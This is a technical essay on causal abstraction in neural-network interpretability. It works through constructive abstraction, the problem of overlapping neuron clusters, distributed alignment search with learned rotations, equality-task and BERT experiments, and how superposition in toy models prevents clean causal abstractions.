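# Superposition as an obstacle to causal abstraction by disjoint clusters of neurons

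## Causal abstraction and why it asks for separate clusters

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory that gives checkable conditions for when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. For example, a weather map shows fronts and pressure systems but leaves out the molecules of the air, and it still works for most purposes because a change in pressure has the effects that the map predicts. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use the theory because a trained network is a causal model that they can measure in every detail but cannot understand from the raw numbers alone.

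One possible use of causal abstraction is to connect human values to an AI system's internal model. People describe what they care about in terms of their own picture of the world, such as whether a patient is in pain or a child is safe. An AI system that plans on a person's behalf has its own internal model, which is likely to be more detailed and to have different parts, and may have no single number that represents pain. Before the person's preferences can guide the system's plans, someone has to find what in that model corresponds to "the patient is in pain".

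*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem of this kind. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there, and the predicted footage can't settle this because a thief could put a picture in front of the camera. The system's internal model may well contain the answer, but in its own terms rather than the owner's.

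One proposal is to treat the person's picture as a causal abstraction of the AI's internal model, with the person's picture as the high-level model and the network as the low-level model. A good match between them has to hold under interventions as well as observation. Some quantity inside the network may rise and fall with the patient's pain in every ordinary case but represent something else, such as a prediction of what the nurse will write on the chart. Giving the patient a painkiller wouldn't reveal the difference, because it changes both the pain and the chart, but forging a chart entry would, because it changes only the chart.

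### Models, interventions and exact transformations

A causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from the values of the others. A neural network fits this definition, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats each neuron as a variable whose mechanism is given by its weights and activation function. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so that its usual causes no longer affect it, and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. The notation X ← 1 means "set X to 1".

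Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the basic way of comparing two such models in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Their notion, exact transformation, uses two maps. The first, τ, turns each complete state of the low-level model into a state of the high-level model. The second, ω, turns each allowed low-level intervention into a high-level one, and it must preserve order: an intervention that fixes more at the low level never fixes less at the high level. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

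τ(outcome of the low-level model under i) = outcome of the high-level model under ω(i).

Intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. Rubenstein and colleagues worked with probabilities, so their outcomes are distributions over states. For a deterministic neural network, the outcomes are single states.

### Constructive abstraction

Exact transformation leaves the form of τ open. Constructive abstraction, the version that most later work uses, restricts τ. It divides the low-level variables into disjoint clusters, one for each high-level variable, and ignores any variables left over. A separate map computes each high-level variable from the values in its cluster only, and τ consists of these maps. This τ then determines ω. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one when τ maps the set of low-level states compatible with the first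 exactly onto the set of high-level states compatible with the second.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) illustrates clusters with a study of restaurant meals. The low-level variables are the restaurant, the dish, the amounts of carbohydrate (C), fat (F) and protein (P), and the customer's body mass index. The high-level model keeps the dish and the body mass index, ignores the restaurant, and puts C, F and P into one cluster, which it maps to the number of calories, 4C + 9F + 4P. A meal of 5 units of carbohydrate and a meal of 5 units of protein both have 20 calories. If protein and carbohydrate affected body mass index differently, these two meals would have different effects, and no high-level mechanism could be right for both.

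Geiger and colleagues prove that every such arrangement of clusters and maps breaks down into three steps: drop some variables, merge each cluster into one variable, and merge values of that variable that need no distinction. Their worked example is a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons,

- Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

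where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and its output is half their sum. For the inputs 5 and 3 the hidden neurons take the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The first step drops Y₃, so that the output neuron takes x₁ + x₂ directly from the inputs. The second merges Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable Y*, whose value is a pair of numbers. The third keeps a single bit of that pair, namely whether the first input is the larger. What remains is an algorithm that anyone can read: compare the two numbers, then output the first or the second accordingly.

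To test such a claim on a network, researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace part of its state with the value that part would have on another input, the source. They make the matching replacement in the high-level model and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions for which the outputs match. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

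The network for the larger of two numbers shows how much stricter IIA can be. If the base is 1 and 4 and the source is 5 and 3, carrying over the values of Y₁ and Y₂ gives the network hidden values of 2, 0 and 5 and an output of 3.5. The high-level algorithm is given the comparison result "the first is larger" together with the inputs 1 and 4, and it outputs 1. The third step discards the size of the gap between the numbers, which the output neuron needs. With whole-number inputs from 1 to 3, the network and the algorithm agree on all nine inputs but on only 19 of the 81 pairs of base and source, an IIA of about 23 per cent. The algorithm obtained by stopping after the second step agrees with the network on all 81. Geiger and colleagues present the final algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network, but on these numbers that holds only if the comparison is never set independently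 of the inputs.

### How the clusters came into the definition

Rubenstein and colleagues gave no criterion for choosing among the many exact transformations a model can have. Beckers and Halpern (2018) argued in *Abstracting Causal Models* that the definition of an exact transformation is too permissive, and two of their examples have become standard references.

In the first example, two models share the same two binary variables. In the first model, X₁ causes X₂, and the only allowed interventions set X₁. In the second, the two variables have separate causes, and the only allowed interventions set both to the same value. Either way, both variables end up with the chosen value, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link between the variables. In the second example, the supposed high-level model has an extra switch that everything else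 depends on. Since τ always maps to "switch on", the model can behave in any way when the switch is off, and it is more detailed than the low-level model it is meant to summarise.

Geiger and colleagues correctly cite these two cases as exact transformations that are not constructive abstractions, but neither case involves overlapping clusters. The first relies on the free choice of ω, and the second uses a τ that never reaches part of the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern closed both gaps by deriving ω from τ and requiring τ to reach every high-level state. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which they wrote with Frederick Eberhardt, keeps this narrower notion and calls exact transformation "arguably too flexible".

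Beckers and Halpern then defined two stricter notions. In a strong abstraction, every hard intervention on the high-level model has a low-level counterpart, and the two models must agree under every low-level intervention that has a high-level meaning. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction that also has separate clusters. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive, but they had no proof. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) takes up the same conjecture and connects it with the existence of a partition of the low-level variables. If the conjecture is true, anyone who wants full freedom to intervene on the high-level variables has to accept separate clusters.

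In practice, researchers adopted clusters without a proof. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied both strong and constructive abstraction to neural networks. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) describes constructive abstraction as stricter and typically more useful, and *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) still builds its abstraction maps from clusters.

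### What goes wrong when clusters overlap

If two high-level variables, X and Z, have separate clusters, fixing the variables in X's cluster doesn't change the mechanisms in Z's cluster, and Z can change only if X is one of its causes. If the clusters share a low-level variable, fixing that variable to set X also cuts it off from its usual causes, and so changes one of the variables that determine Z. Z's value can then change, or Z can lose part of its range, even if X has no causal influence on it.

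The argument is often shortened to the claim that no hard intervention can set one of the two variables and leave the other free. This is true for some overlapping clusters. Beckers and Halpern consider a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, and two high-level variables: the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The 2,500 pixels in the upper left quarter count towards both. If the whole upper half is black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels, so no setting of pixels corresponds to fixing one count and nothing else.

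As a general rule, however, the short version is too strong, as another of their examples shows. Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be three fair coins with values 0 and 1, and define two high-level variables, "X₁ or X₃" and "X₂ or X₃". Every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart here. For example, setting X₁ to 1 sets the first variable to 1 without affecting the second. The problem comes from the shared coin, X₃. Setting it to 0 fixes neither high-level variable, so it corresponds to doing nothing at the high level. But it raises the probability that both variables are 0 from 1/8 to 1/4, so the high-level model would have to assign both probabilities to the same situation.

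In a third case, from physics, an object's kinetic energy is ½mv² and its potential energy is 9.81mh, where m is its mass, v its speed and h its height. Doubling the mass doubles both energies, and a model that contains only the two energies has no event that corresponds to this change. Beckers and Halpern add that a weaker abstraction is still possible if one allows only interventions that set mass, speed and height together.

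Xia and Bareinboim give the fullest discussion of an overlap, using the example of a company board. Alice, the chief executive, and two vice presidents, Bob and Charlie, each vote for (+1), against (−1) or abstain (0). Two high-level variables summarise their votes, A, B and C. X is the majority vote, the sign of A + B + C. Z is Alice's vote unless she abstains, in which case it is the sign of B + C. If Alice votes for and the other two vote against, X is −1 and Z is +1. Both variables depend on all three votes, so X and Z cannot have separate clusters of votes.

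The table lists what someone has to fix in order to guarantee a given value.

| Value wanted | Votes to fix | Effect on the other variable |
|---|---|---|
| Z = +1 | Alice for | X can still take any value, but one of its three votes has changed |
| Z = 0 | Alice abstains, Bob and Charlie cancel out | X is 0 |
| X = +1 | any two votes for | With Alice among the two, Z is +1; otherwise Z follows Alice but cannot be 0 |
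| X = 0 | all three, with sum 0 | Z equals Alice's vote |

The first row shows again that the short version of the argument is overstated, since Alice's vote alone determines Z but not X. Her vote can still change X. If Bob's and Charlie's votes cancel out and Alice switches from against to for, X moves from −1 to +1 along with Z. The effect on X also depends on which votes produce Z = +1, and the instruction "set Z to +1" does not specify them. X is −1 if Alice votes for while the vice presidents stay against, and +1 if she abstains and they both vote for.

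### Two views of the ban on overlap

Xia and Bareinboim concede that the board's two summaries look like a reasonable abstraction, but they object that causal questions about them lose their meaning. In their framework, a low-level quantity has a high-level counterpart only if it concerns whole clusters. For example, the probability that a meal has 20 calories has a counterpart in the calorie model, but the probability that it contains 5 units of carbohydrate does not. Without clusters, this test can't be applied, and they see no general answer to what Alice's vote would mean in terms of X and Z, or what setting Z would mean in terms of votes. The answer might vary from case to case, and sometimes no answer may make sense. They propose putting all three votes into one cluster and working with a single high-level variable, provided that nobody needs to ask how Z affects X.

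In a neural network, this remedy can leave the high-level model unable to treat concepts as separate causes. If every concept in a layer draws on every neuron, the only cluster left is the whole layer. Geiger and colleagues call the ban on overlap a "shortcoming" of the existing theory because networks typically spread quantities over overlapping sets of neurons. They trace the difficulty to the hard intervention, which replaces a variable's whole mechanism and so cannot single out a quantity that occupies only part of several variables.

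Their solution is a more general operation, the interventional, which takes the existing mechanism and returns a modified one. Most interventionals are too irregular to count as setting a variable, but some families of them share two properties with hard interventions. Operations on different targets can be applied in either order, and the later of two operations on the same target overrides the earlier one. For example, "make the tens digit 9" turns 347 into 397 and leaves the hundreds and units digits unchanged. The three digits are parts of one variable, but each can be set without changing the others, so they behave like three separate variables.

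The two positions are closer than they sound. Geiger and colleagues also require separate clusters, but only after a bijective translation, which is a one-to-one, lossless redescription of the low-level model in new variables. Rotating a layer's activations is one example, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. The disagreement is therefore about whether a suitable redescription exists, which varies from case to case. The two energies have one, because positive mass, speed and height translate one-to-one into kinetic energy, potential energy and mass. Setting the kinetic energy then means adjusting the speed while mass and height stay the same. There is no such redescription for the board, because separate variables must be able to take every combination of values, and no set of votes yields X = +1 together with Z = 0. On examples like the board's, Xia and Bareinboim's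 objection therefore holds even if the more general kind of intervention is allowed.

### Polysemantic neurons, distributed features and superposition

In a neural network, the candidates for high-level variables are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. Writers often use three terms interchangeably for the ways features and neurons can fail to match one to one, but one term describes a neuron, another a feature, and the third a whole layer.

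A neuron is polysemantic if it helps represent several unrelated features. For example, a neuron might respond both to French text and to dates. We then can't tell from a high value which of the two is present, and setting the neuron by hand interferes with both.

A feature is distributed if the network represents it across several neurons. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores only whether a sentence is positive in tone, and a positive sentence adds 0.6 to the first neuron and 0.8 to the second. The pair (0.6, 0.8) is the feature direction. The feature is distributed, but neither neuron is polysemantic, because the layer stores only one feature. The two neurons can together serve as that feature's cluster.

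If the same layer also stores a second feature, formality, along the direction (0.8, −0.6), both features are distributed and both neurons are polysemantic, so no division of the neurons gives each feature its own cluster. But the two directions are perpendicular. The sum of 0.6 times the first neuron's value and 0.8 times the second's measures how positive a sentence is, and formality contributes 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 to that sum. Rotating the axes to match the two directions gives each feature its own coordinate, so the clusters are separate again.

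Superposition occurs when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. If the same two neurons also store a third feature, such as the presence of a question, along the direction (1, 0), then a question adds 0.6 to the reading for positive tone and 0.8 to the reading for formality, even in a sentence that is neither positive nor formal. This is called interference. Choosing different directions can only redistribute it, because a plane cannot contain three mutually perpendicular lines. A rotation doesn't help either, because it provides only two new coordinates for three features. Superposition therefore rules out separate clusters of rotated coordinates, as well as the separate clusters of neurons that polysemantic neurons already rule out.

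A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units of a large learned dictionary. These units, called latents, can outnumber the layer's neurons and may or may not match the features. A transcoder is a similar sparse network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input.

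## An equality-checking network: overlap that a rotation removes

Rotating the axes was enough to separate tone and formality, although both used the same two neurons. The best-known demonstration of this in a trained model uses a small network that compares two pairs of objects.

The network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer True if both pairs contain equal objects or if neither does. For example, the answer is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but False for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair is equal. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) took this "hierarchical equality" task from psychology, where it is used to test relational reasoning.

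The natural algorithm has the shape of a tree. It checks whether the left pair is equal, checks whether the right pair is equal, and then checks whether the two results agree. As a high-level model, it has four input variables, an output, and two intermediate variables, left equality and right equality. Other algorithms could compute only left equality and leave everything else to the final step, or store the first object until the end. Because all of these algorithms give the same answers, researchers need interventions to find out which one a network uses.

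### A network whose neurons do split

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues first build a network by hand so that the tree is a constructive abstraction of it. The objects are three shapes, each represented by two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. The first hidden layer has eight neurons. Four of them receive only the left pair, and together they add up the absolute differences between its two objects. The other four do the same for the right pair. If D₁ and D₂ are the two totals, the rest of the network computes

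score = |D₁ − D₂| − (1 − ε)(D₁ + D₂),

where ε is a small positive number. If both pairs are equal, both totals are zero and so is the score. If only the left pair is equal, the score is εD₂, which is positive. If neither pair is equal, the subtracted term outweighs the first one and the score is negative. A positive score therefore means that the answer is False. (The published description attaches the label True to a positive score, which seems to be a slip.)

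On the input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the left four neurons are all 0 and the right four are 1.494, 0, 0 and 0.123, so D₂ is 1.617. With ε = 0.1, the score is about 0.16 and the answer is False. If we replace the right four neurons with their values from a run on (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), where the right pair is equal, all eight neurons are 0, the score is 0, and the answer changes to True. The tree gives the same answer if we set right equality to True.

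The left four neurons are the cluster for left equality, and the right four are the cluster for right equality. The size of D₁ or D₂ can vary without affecting the answer, as long as zero stays zero and ε is small. In the network for the larger of two numbers, the output depended on the size of a gap, and the high-level model failed because it discarded that size. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. Geiger and colleagues provide code that confirms the match across these interventions.

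Even in this network, the neurons split cleanly into clusters only in the first hidden layer. The abstraction leaves out the next layer, where two neurons compare D₁ with D₂ and so depend on both pairs and belong to neither cluster.

If we train a network on the task instead of choosing its weights, the split is no longer visible. Each neuron in the first hidden layer can receive input from all four objects, and Geiger and colleagues note that we can't tell from the weights whether the network implements the tree. The network may still represent the two equalities separately, but along directions that each combine several neurons.

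### Two variables in two tilted neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a much smaller model. It has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and its output Z is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Between the inputs and the output are two neurons, which hold the inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees:

- Y₁ = 0.940x₁ + 0.342x₂
- Y₂ = −0.342x₁ + 0.940x₂

The numbers are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. The output neuron undoes the tilt, adds the two recovered values and checks whether the sum is exactly 2. The model has four possible hidden states.

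| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden state (Y₁, Y₂) | Output Z |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.940, −0.342) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0.342, 0.940) | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1.282, 0.598) | 1 |

Suppose someone assigns Y₁ to the first variable and Y₂ to the second, which seems reasonable given the large weights. To test this, they run the model on (1, 1) but copy in Y₁ from a run on (0, 1). This should change the first variable from 1 to 0 and leave the second at 1. Instead, the hidden state becomes (0.342, 0.598), which is not in the table. Undoing the tilt gives about (0.12, 0.68), so neither variable has a valid value. The intervention changed the first variable by the wrong amount and also changed the second.

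The problem doesn't change the output here, which is 0, as the high-level model predicts, but it does change the output of the reverse swap. Copying Y₁ from (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) gives a state that decodes to about (0.88, 1.32). The sum is 2.20 rather than 2, so the output is 0 when it should be 1. Over all 16 combinations of base and source, the model and the high-level algorithm agree on 13, an IIA of about 81 per cent, but in 12 of those 13 both outputs are 0. The output should be 1 after four of the swaps, and it is 1 after only one of them, in which the base and source are identical.

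Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees before each swap makes all 16 swaps give the right output. For example, the states for the base (1, 1) and the source (0, 1) then have the coordinates (1, 1) and (0, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (0, 1), and undoing the rotation gives (0.342, 0.940), the state that the model reaches on the input (0, 1) without intervention. This swap changes both neurons, lowering Y₁ by 0.940 and raising Y₂ by 0.342, which removes only the first variable's contribution.

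### Editing a mechanism instead of replacing it

No hard intervention on the two neurons could do this in general. If we want the first variable to be 0 while the second continues to follow its input, Y₁ has to be 0.342x₂ and Y₂ has to be 0.940x₂. Both still depend on x₂, so neither can be a constant. What we need is an interventional, which can modify the values the neurons would otherwise have. For "set the first variable to 0", it is

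- new Y₁ = 0.117Y₁ + 0.321Y₂
- new Y₂ = 0.321Y₁ + 0.883Y₂

A soft intervention, by comparison, replaces the mechanism with another function, not necessarily a constant, without reference to the old one.

Such edits must obey two laws that hard interventions also obey. Geiger and colleagues call these laws commutativity (edits to different variables give the same result in any order) and left-annihilativity (a later edit to a variable cancels an earlier edit to it).

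The edits to the tilted model obey both laws. Starting from (1.282, 0.598), we can set the first variable to 0 and reach (0.342, 0.940), then set the second to 0 and reach (0, 0). In the opposite order, we pass through (0.940, −0.342) and end at the same point. Flipping a binary variable violates the second law, because a second flip restores the original mechanism, whereas a second "set to 1" would leave the variable at 1. A flip is a valid change to a model, but it doesn't set the variable to a particular value.

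An intervention algebra is a family of edits with the same algebraic structure as hard interventions. Geiger and colleagues prove that the two laws are enough to produce this structure. They group all edits to the same target, treat each group as a new variable, and treat each edit in the group as one of that variable's values. Any sequence of edits can then be reduced to a standard form by deleting every edit that a later one cancels and sorting the rest. For example, "first variable to 0, second to 1, first to 1" reduces to "first to 1, second to 1". Hard interventions reduce in the same way, so the two systems have the same algebraic structure.

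But we can't identify the variables a network uses from these laws alone. The hard interventions on the original two neurons, which failed, also satisfy them. The laws only guarantee that the edits behave like settings of some set of variables. We need further tests to show that these variables match the high-level ones.

### Bijective translation

Geiger and colleagues obtain such families of edits from bijective translations, which also determine the mechanisms of the new model. The new variables' next values come from translating the current state back into the old variables, applying the old mechanisms, and translating the result forward. In the tilted model, the new hidden variables are x₁ and x₂, and the output checks whether their sum is 2.

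Every hard intervention on the new variables corresponds to an edit of the old mechanisms. The edited mechanisms compute the state as usual, translate it into the new variables, overwrite the chosen variable, and translate the result back. Geiger and colleagues use this correspondence to prove that a bijective translation is always an exact transformation of the original model.

Rotating a layer by any angle gives an equally exact description of the network, so a translation by itself is not a discovery about the network. Researchers have to test whether the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the translated network. A poor choice of rotation fails this test, as the unrotated neurons did above.

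The theory allows translations other than rotations. Many researchers work with the linear representation hypothesis, that linear directions are sufficient for analysing what networks represent. If it is correct, rotations should be enough. Geiger and colleagues don't want to build that assumption into their definition of modular features, and they cite "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks as a case that seems to need a non-linear translation. They define modular features as any set of variables that form an intervention algebra and are accessible through a bijective translation.

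### How DAS finds the rotation

We knew the angle in the tilted model, but nobody knows the rotation in advance for a trained network with many neurons. DAS learns it while keeping the network and the high-level model fixed.

1. The researcher chooses a layer of n neurons and decides how many rotated coordinates each high-level variable gets. DAS starts from some orthogonal n × n matrix R, which can rotate or reflect the activations but preserves lengths and angles.
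2. The network runs on a base input and on one source input for each variable that the researcher wants to change. Multiplying the layer's activations by R gives their rotated coordinates.
3. In the base's rotated coordinates, DAS replaces the block that belongs to each variable with the same block from that variable's source. All other coordinates keep their base values.
4. The inverse of R turns the result back into neuron activations, and the network completes its computation from there.
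5. The high-level model undergoes the matching interchange intervention, and its output becomes the target. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the network's output, which is large when the network gives the target a low probability.
6. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss over many combinations of base and sources, while a suitable parameterisation keeps R orthogonal.

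For two variables, steps 2 to 4 amount to

new activations = R⁻¹(P₀R·base + P₁R·source₁ + P₂R·source₂),

where P₁ and P₂ each keep the coordinates of one variable and set the others to zero, and P₀ keeps the coordinates that belong to neither. The blocks are disjoint, so this is still a search for separate clusters. Earlier methods searched through groups of neurons one by one, whereas DAS can improve its clusters gradually because a rotation can change by a small amount. The choice of layer and the sizes of the blocks remain a matter of trial and error.

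### The first results

Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons on the equality task, with random vectors as the objects. The networks answered perfectly, even on vectors they had not seen in training. The researchers then looked for three high-level models: the full tree, a model with left equality only, and a model that remembers only the first object. They compared DAS with two kinds of neuron clusters. One came from a search over blocks of neighbouring neurons, and the other from replacing the rotation DAS had learned with the nearest arrangement that lines up with single neurons. The table gives the best IIA in the first layer. Guessing would achieve about 0.50.

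| High-level model | DAS | Search over neuron blocks | Neuron clusters nearest to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right equality | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The network therefore contains the two equalities as separate causes, although they overlap in its neurons. The low score for the first object's identity also shows that DAS can't fit just any algorithm that solves the task. The researchers applied a second rotation inside the block for left equality to test whether it stored the objects themselves. IIA for the first object's identity was at most 0.51, so the network appears to store whether the objects are equal without storing their identities.

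The comparison with neurons is not conclusive, because the search missed better arrangements. Its best score for the full tree was 0.60, but the nearest neuron clusters scored 0.73. There are about 43 million ways to divide 16 neurons between two clusters and a remainder, and blocks of neighbours are a small fraction of them. The IIA values are also the best of three runs and were measured on the data DAS used to learn the rotation. A perfect score on 16 neurons is still strong evidence for the rotated clusters, but nobody has shown that 0.73 is the highest score neuron clusters can reach.

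The match disappears in deeper layers. The best IIA for the full tree was 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) repeats the equality experiment with several kinds of translation and interprets the drop as a sign that linear transformations can no longer manipulate the information easily. Alternatively, the network may have begun to combine the two equalities into its answer, which would leave less to swap.

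A learned rotation could in principle exploit accidental features of a network's weights, so Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. In small networks, DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance. It began to succeed when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. The trained networks, with 16 or 32 neurons, are much smaller than that.

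### Larger models

The same 2023 study applied DAS to BERT, a language model with 768 dimensions per layer, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. A negation reverses the direction, so people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The high-level model has one variable for the relation between the two words and another for whether there is a negation.

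In the ninth layer, DAS found a perfect match on its training data, with 256 rotated coordinates for each variable. The nearest neuron clusters had an IIA of 0.51. (The paper also prints results for a search over neuron blocks, but they are identical to those for the small equality network in all nine places, so they are probably a copying error.) This time, the second rotation split the block for the relation between the words almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT seems to have stored the two words' identities separately, rather than the relation between them. So a perfect IIA for a variable doesn't establish that the network has computed that variable by that layer.

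Geiger and colleagues examined only the one position in the text that BERT uses for its final judgement, because a rotation across all positions would have been too large. A rotation of one position's 768 dimensions has about 295,000 adjustable parameters, and a joint rotation of 20 positions would have about 118 million.

DAS is now a common method. The 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction* lists eight further studies that used it between 2023 and 2025, and researchers also use it as a benchmark for SAEs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tested both linear and non-linear translations on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to work out which of two people receives something. After "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", for example, the model should continue with "Mary". Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned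 to do this, but the study could align the same algorithm with all of them. The algorithm can't explain how the smaller models do the task, because they don't do it. This result suggests that a high IIA is weaker evidence of a real match when the translation has more freedom. Even a plain rotation can produce a false match, as the case of gender and verb number will show.

### As many axes as dimensions

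In the equality network, each high-level variable still has its own cluster, with no overlap between clusters, but the clusters consist of rotated axes instead of neurons.

A layer with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular axes, however we rotate it, so it has room for at most n separate clusters. In practice, it can run out of room with far fewer. In the 16-neuron network, IIA was 0.88 with one axis for each equality and 0.97 with two. The perfect score required eight axes for each equality, so two yes-or-no variables took up the entire layer.

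## Five features in two neurons: overlap that no rotation removes

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks that fit five features into a layer of two neurons, which can be split into at most two separate clusters. They generated the features themselves so, unlike with a language model, they knew exactly what the layer had to represent.

### The toy model

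The network compresses a list of n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore the list. Each of the n numbers is the strength of one feature. A feature is absent, with strength 0, with probability S, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. S is the feature's sparsity. If x is the list of strengths, h the hidden state and x′ the restored list, the network computes

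- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column Wᵢ of the matrix W is a feature direction, so feature i adds xᵢWᵢ to the hidden state. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of the hidden state with the same direction, adds a bias bᵢ and applies a ReLU. The loss that training reduces is

loss = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

averaged over many inputs. The importance Iᵢ represents how useful the feature would be for a real network's task.

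Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, in directions that form a pentagon. A network without the final ReLU keeps only the two most important features at any sparsity.

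### Why rare features share dimensions

For the network without a ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls when the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference, and it always outweighs the gain from storing more features than there are dimensions.

The ReLU makes part of this interference harmless. If feature i is the only feature present and has strength 1, it adds an error of ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)² to feature j. A negative overlap therefore adds no error, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap. Errors remain when several features occur together, but that happens less often as the features become rarer.

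*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case of two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the hidden state h is the first minus the second. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both readouts give 0. The expected squared error is 2p², compared with p if the network stores one feature and always treats the other as absent. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.1 it reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.02. A linear readout can't do this, because it leaves half the variance of each feature unexplained for every p.

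The advantage extends beyond tiny layers. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) derives it for large numbers of features that are independent, alike and rarely active. Under these conditions, a network that represents only one feature per dimension never reaches the lowest possible loss.

### The pentagon

The following calculations are worked arithmetic on an idealised pentagon. Its five directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart, numbered around the circle:

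- W₁ = (1, 0)
- W₂ = (0.309, 0.951)
- W₃ = (−0.809, 0.588)
- W₄ = (−0.809, −0.588)
- W₅ = (0.309, −0.951)

The proposed high-level model has five variables, one for the strength of each feature, and each can be set independently. It fails as a constructive abstraction in three ways.

There are too few clusters. With at most two available, at least three of the five variables have none.

The features also interfere with one another. Raising feature 1 by one unit raises its own reading by 1, raises the readings of features 2 and 5 by 0.309, and lowers those of features 3 and 4 by 0.809. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m for the sum of squared overlaps between d directions of length 1 in m dimensions. For five directions in a plane the bound is 7.5, which the pentagon meets exactly. Using separate directions for reading can't remove the interference, because a clean readout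 would need a five-by-five table of effects with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. That table has rank 5, and any linear readout from two dimensions has rank at most 2.

The most serious failure is that different combinations of features can produce the same hidden state. Features 1 and 3 together give

W₁ + W₃ = (0.191, 0.588) = 0.618W₂,

which is exactly the state that feature 2 produces alone at strength 0.618. All five features at equal strength add up to (0, 0), the same state as no features at all. A map τ from neuron states to feature states would have to give two answers for one state, so it doesn't exist once such combinations are allowed. Even a non-linear bijective translation can't help, because it can only redescribe the same two numbers.

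If features only occur one at a time, τ does exist, because each feature then has its own line from the origin. But in that case the five variables can't take every combination of values, which was also the problem with the two summaries of the company board's votes.

### An approximate abstraction

A bias of −0.309 removes the interference when only one feature is present. The table shows the network's readout after the ReLU when the listed features are present at strength 1.

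| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.191 | 1.309 | 0.191 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network correctly identifies a feature that is active alone, but its reading is 0.309 too low, so a feature weaker than 0.309 gives no reading. Trained networks partly compensate by making the directions longer. The network also correctly identifies two neighbouring features, such as 1 and 2, when they are active together. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, it gives a reading only for feature 2, the same one it would give if feature 2 were active alone at strength 0.618.

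If each feature is either absent or at full strength, there are 32 combinations, and the network identifies exactly the right set of features in 16 of them. Its overall accuracy depends on how often each combination occurs. If each feature is present independently in 5 per cent of inputs, the network is right on 98.9 per cent of all inputs. Its accuracy falls to 95.9 per cent when each feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs, and to 50 per cent when each is present in half.

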